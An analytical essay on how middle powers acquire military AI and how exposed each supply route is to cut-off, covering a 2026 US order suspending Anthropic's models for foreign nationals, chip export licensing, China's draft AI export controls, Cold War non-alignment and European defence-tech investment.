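Middle powers get military AI through arms exports, commercial contracts, open-weight models and cheap parts. These routes differ most in what happens if a supplier later decides to stop supplying them.

A buyer of ordinary weapons can usually keep using them for some time after the supplier cuts off support. The United States stopped supplying Iran with parts for its F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept them flying throughout the war with Iraq in the 1980s and for decades afterwards by smuggling in parts and stripping some aircraft to repair others.

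A buyer of an online service may lose access with no time to prepare. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, so Anthropic had to switch off both models for everybody. Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards and that the order was a misunderstanding. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

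The order applied to allies too. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan among the countries affected. The cut-off did not last, and in November Anthropic released a newer Fable model for general use. Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. But a headquarters that had built its planning around Fable 5 would have lost it in one evening, without warning or a hearing. NATO took this kind of risk in 2025 when it bought a version of Maven from Palantir for its operational command, though a military contract may protect a customer better than a commercial subscription.

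Satellite links have a similar weakness. Ukrainian units send video and coordinates over Starlink, a network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered staff to switch off coverage over part of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even if the report is wrong, no other network could have replaced Starlink at short notice.

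Chips are the hardest part to replace, and American controls aimed at China now affect third countries too. Most recently, the November 2026 rule on rented chips, from the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026), also requires new licences for selling advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because American officials see a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence. None of the five countries is an American enemy, and their armed forces may have no role in passing chips on.

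Cheap parts are harder to control because so many shops sell them, but most of the factories are in China. On 5 August 2026, Beijing tightened its export controls on drone-related goods bound for the United States, according to a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities. A middle power that builds drones with Chinese motors and sells them to American forces may now have to look for motors made elsewhere.

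### China's draft controls on AI exports

A downloaded open-weight model is the safest of these supplies because nobody can take it back. But most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and China may release fewer of them. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had met with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

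On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, with public comment open until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Anything already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes these licences as automatic and reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

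The draft is much stricter about military AI. It would ban exports of the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence, and of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Under these rules, a foreign army could still download and adapt a general Chinese model, but it could not buy the version the Chinese military uses.

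The direct effect on middle powers would therefore be small for now. The licensing system itself would matter more, because Beijing could later make the automatic licences conditional. If it did, the usefulness of the models a country had already downloaded would depend on the task. A two-year-old model may still be good at reading vehicle repair records but much less useful for defending a network against an attacker with a new one.

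### Non-alignment then and now

Many governments hope to avoid choosing between American and Chinese AI, as some avoided choosing sides in the Cold War. Twenty-five countries attended the first summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Belgrade in 1961. India, one of its leaders, flew British and French aircraft and then built Soviet MiG-21s under licence. When India and Pakistan went to war in 1965, the United States stopped arms supplies to both. Pakistan, an American ally, suffered more because most of its equipment was American. The order of June 2026 also affected allies most, because they were the most likely to be using American models.

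Non-alignment worked when two sellers offered roughly equivalent goods and each feared losing the customer to the other. Those conditions exist today for armed drones, which buyers can also get from Turkey or Israel. They exist to a large extent for AI models, and a country can run a Chinese model on American chips, which combines the two suppliers more closely than most Cold War air forces did. They don't exist for the most advanced chips, because Chinese developers can't get enough good ones themselves. That is why the UAE could buy Chinese drones despite American displeasure but gave up Chinese equipment to get American computing.

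Middle powers might get better terms by acting together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can preserve a meaningful choice. The Non-Aligned Movement is a discouraging precedent, since its members cooperated far more in UN votes than in technology, and India and Egypt soon dropped a joint fighter jet project. But today's middle powers have more to trade, because advanced chips depend on Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies.

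### Is the gap closing?

Bego thinks high defence spending could help smaller powers catch up. Governments would be the first big customers for local AI companies, as the Pentagon was for Silicon Valley, and the money would attract engineers and investors who could later serve civilians. EU members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double the figure a decade earlier. By some estimates, venture capital for AI with both civilian and military uses grew by around 80% in the EU that year. Bego adds that investors may lose patience with the enormous cost of frontier models. Attention would then shift to cheaper open models and to finding good uses for them, where small countries are at less of a disadvantage.

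Bego recognises that growth from a small base can mislead. American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of all European NATO members together. If European investment grew by 80% a year and American investment by 40%, Europe would overtake the United States in the fifth year, but the gap in dollars would widen for the first two years. Very few industries keep growing by 80% a year for five years.

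The Silicon Valley precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the US government bought every American integrated circuit in 1962, while Europe's money is divided among some 30 defence ministries that often prefer their own national suppliers. Ukraine, Israel and South Korea all face an enemy nearby. Ukraine's main advantage is that its engineers can test a change against Russian jamming within days, and a country at peace cannot gain that by spending more.

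Spending figures support the view that the gap is widening. If EU governments spent 5% of their defence budgets on AI, they would spend about €19 billion a year, well under a tenth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. Suppliers have also begun to hold back their best products. British yards sold Brazil battleships as powerful as any afloat, whereas the United States has shown that it will withdraw a leading model from its allies, and China has considered keeping its own at home. Bego herself accepts that the two countries may turn their lead into a battlefield advantage and pull further ahead. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) offers four scenarios instead of a single forecast, which is sensible when so much depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing.

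The two cases partly concern different technologies. Spending on frontier models is a poor guide to who has the better attack drone, and Bego cites reports that Ukrainian drones have often outperformed Western ones. Several middle powers have caught up with the great powers, or come close, in drones and in software for narrow tasks. They are far behind in computing power and frontier models, and higher defence budgets are unlikely to change that soon. Decision-support systems lie in between. A middle power can rent one now, or spend years connecting its own sensors and records to a system that nobody else can switch off.
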